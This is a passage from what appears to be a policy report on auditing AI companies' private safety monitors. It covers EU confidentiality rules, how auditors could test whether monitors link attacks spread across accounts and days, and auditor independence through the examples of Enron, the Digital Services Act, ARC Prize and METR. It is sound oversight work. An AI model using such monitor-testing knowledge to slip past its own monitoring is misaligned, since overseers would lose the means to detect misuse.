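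The act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. These confidentiality rules address many of the companies' objections, but the data could still be stolen, and an office holding copies of several companies' secrets would be an attractive target. An evaluation in an enclave would fit the rules well, because the Commission could get the results without holding the weights.

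It is less clear how much of a provider's monitoring these powers cover. The act lets the Commission evaluate a model, and a provider might argue that a separate classifier that reads customers' messages is not part of the model. That argument would be weaker if the provider relied on the classifier to make the model safe.

Where customers hold the logs, the provider could give the Commission its code, its alerts and its own tests, but not the bank's messages. The Commission would have to ask the bank for those or test the system with invented messages. Confidentiality also limits what customers learn, since they may see the Commission's conclusion without the evidence for it.

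### Audits of the private monitoring systems

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that neither company had published an independent audit of its design when OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI had promised a technical paper for September 2026. A paper can help outsiders find weaknesses in a design, but they would still have to check that the running system matched the design.

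A useful audit of either system would need at least four checks. The auditor would have to plant attacks spread over several days and accounts to see whether the monitor connected them. Someone would have to read the detection software, including every update, to confirm what it looks for and sends back. They would also need to check the customer's cloud records to see how often that software opened each message. The customers' own staff could review a random sample of flagged and unflagged exchanges and report how many the monitor misclassified.

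No single party could do all of this, because the provider has the software and the customers have the messages and access records. One bank could check its own records, but it would see few real attacks, so reliably estimating how many the monitor misses would require results from many customers. The large-bank security chiefs who negotiated with Anthropic could commission a joint audit more easily than ten small clinics could.

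Independent reviews of other private systems have been useful. The review of SecureDNA by Sherman and colleagues led the developers to fix a flaw, but it covered only the published code. If an audit of OpenAI's or Anthropic's system also covered only published code, it would leave out the part customers most want to know about.

### Who pays, approves and disciplines auditors

The company being audited often has the most money to pay for the audit. Schnabl and colleagues see it as an advantage of their design that developers, rather than regulators with small budgets, could bear the cost. A signed result makes this arrangement less risky because the company can't pay an auditor to change the score afterwards, but the company can still choose the auditor with the easiest test.

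Financial auditing shows why outside auditors need oversight too. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, which gave it a strong reason to keep the client happy. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a board in 2002 with the power to inspect, fine and ban the auditors of listed companies. Congress also restricted the other services these auditors could sell to companies they audit.

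Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit, but the auditor may not have sold them related services in the previous 12 months and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Those rules would be easy to apply to audits of AI monitors.

The ARC Prize Foundation relies on its own rules to manage conflicts of interest. It discloses the donations it accepts from AI companies, which include free use of their models. It promises that donors can't see private questions, influence the tests or delay the results. Staff and board members who own shares in a company, advise it, or have worked or will work there must disclose this and take no part in decisions about testing it. Three academics review the policy but don't check every result. The rules are sensible, but the foundation enforces them itself, so a donor's rival has to trust that they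 work.

Access can also compromise an auditor who takes no money. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning and answered questions about how the company had trained it. In return for this sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve its report before publication. A company can fairly remove its trade secrets from a report, but if it can also block an unwelcome conclusion, readers can't tell whether a favourable report is the auditor's honest view. An outside lawyer could decide which passages to remove, and the auditor could publish the number of deletions and say whether they changed the findings.

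Auditors can be accredited for part of this work. Since 2025, an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing risk and follows them, but not how many intruders a classifier misses. A firm that is good at checking procedures may also know little about testing models.

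The people best qualified to audit a monitor often used to work for an AI company or hope to do so. Excluding all of them would leave few competent auditors, so it is more practical to require disclosure and a waiting period. Auditors also need rules about the private text they see, because a careless auditor can leak the loan officer's note as easily as a careless provider can. The bank can put these rules in a contract and sue if the auditor breaks them, but the client whose divorce became public would have no contract with the auditor and might never learn that an audit took place.
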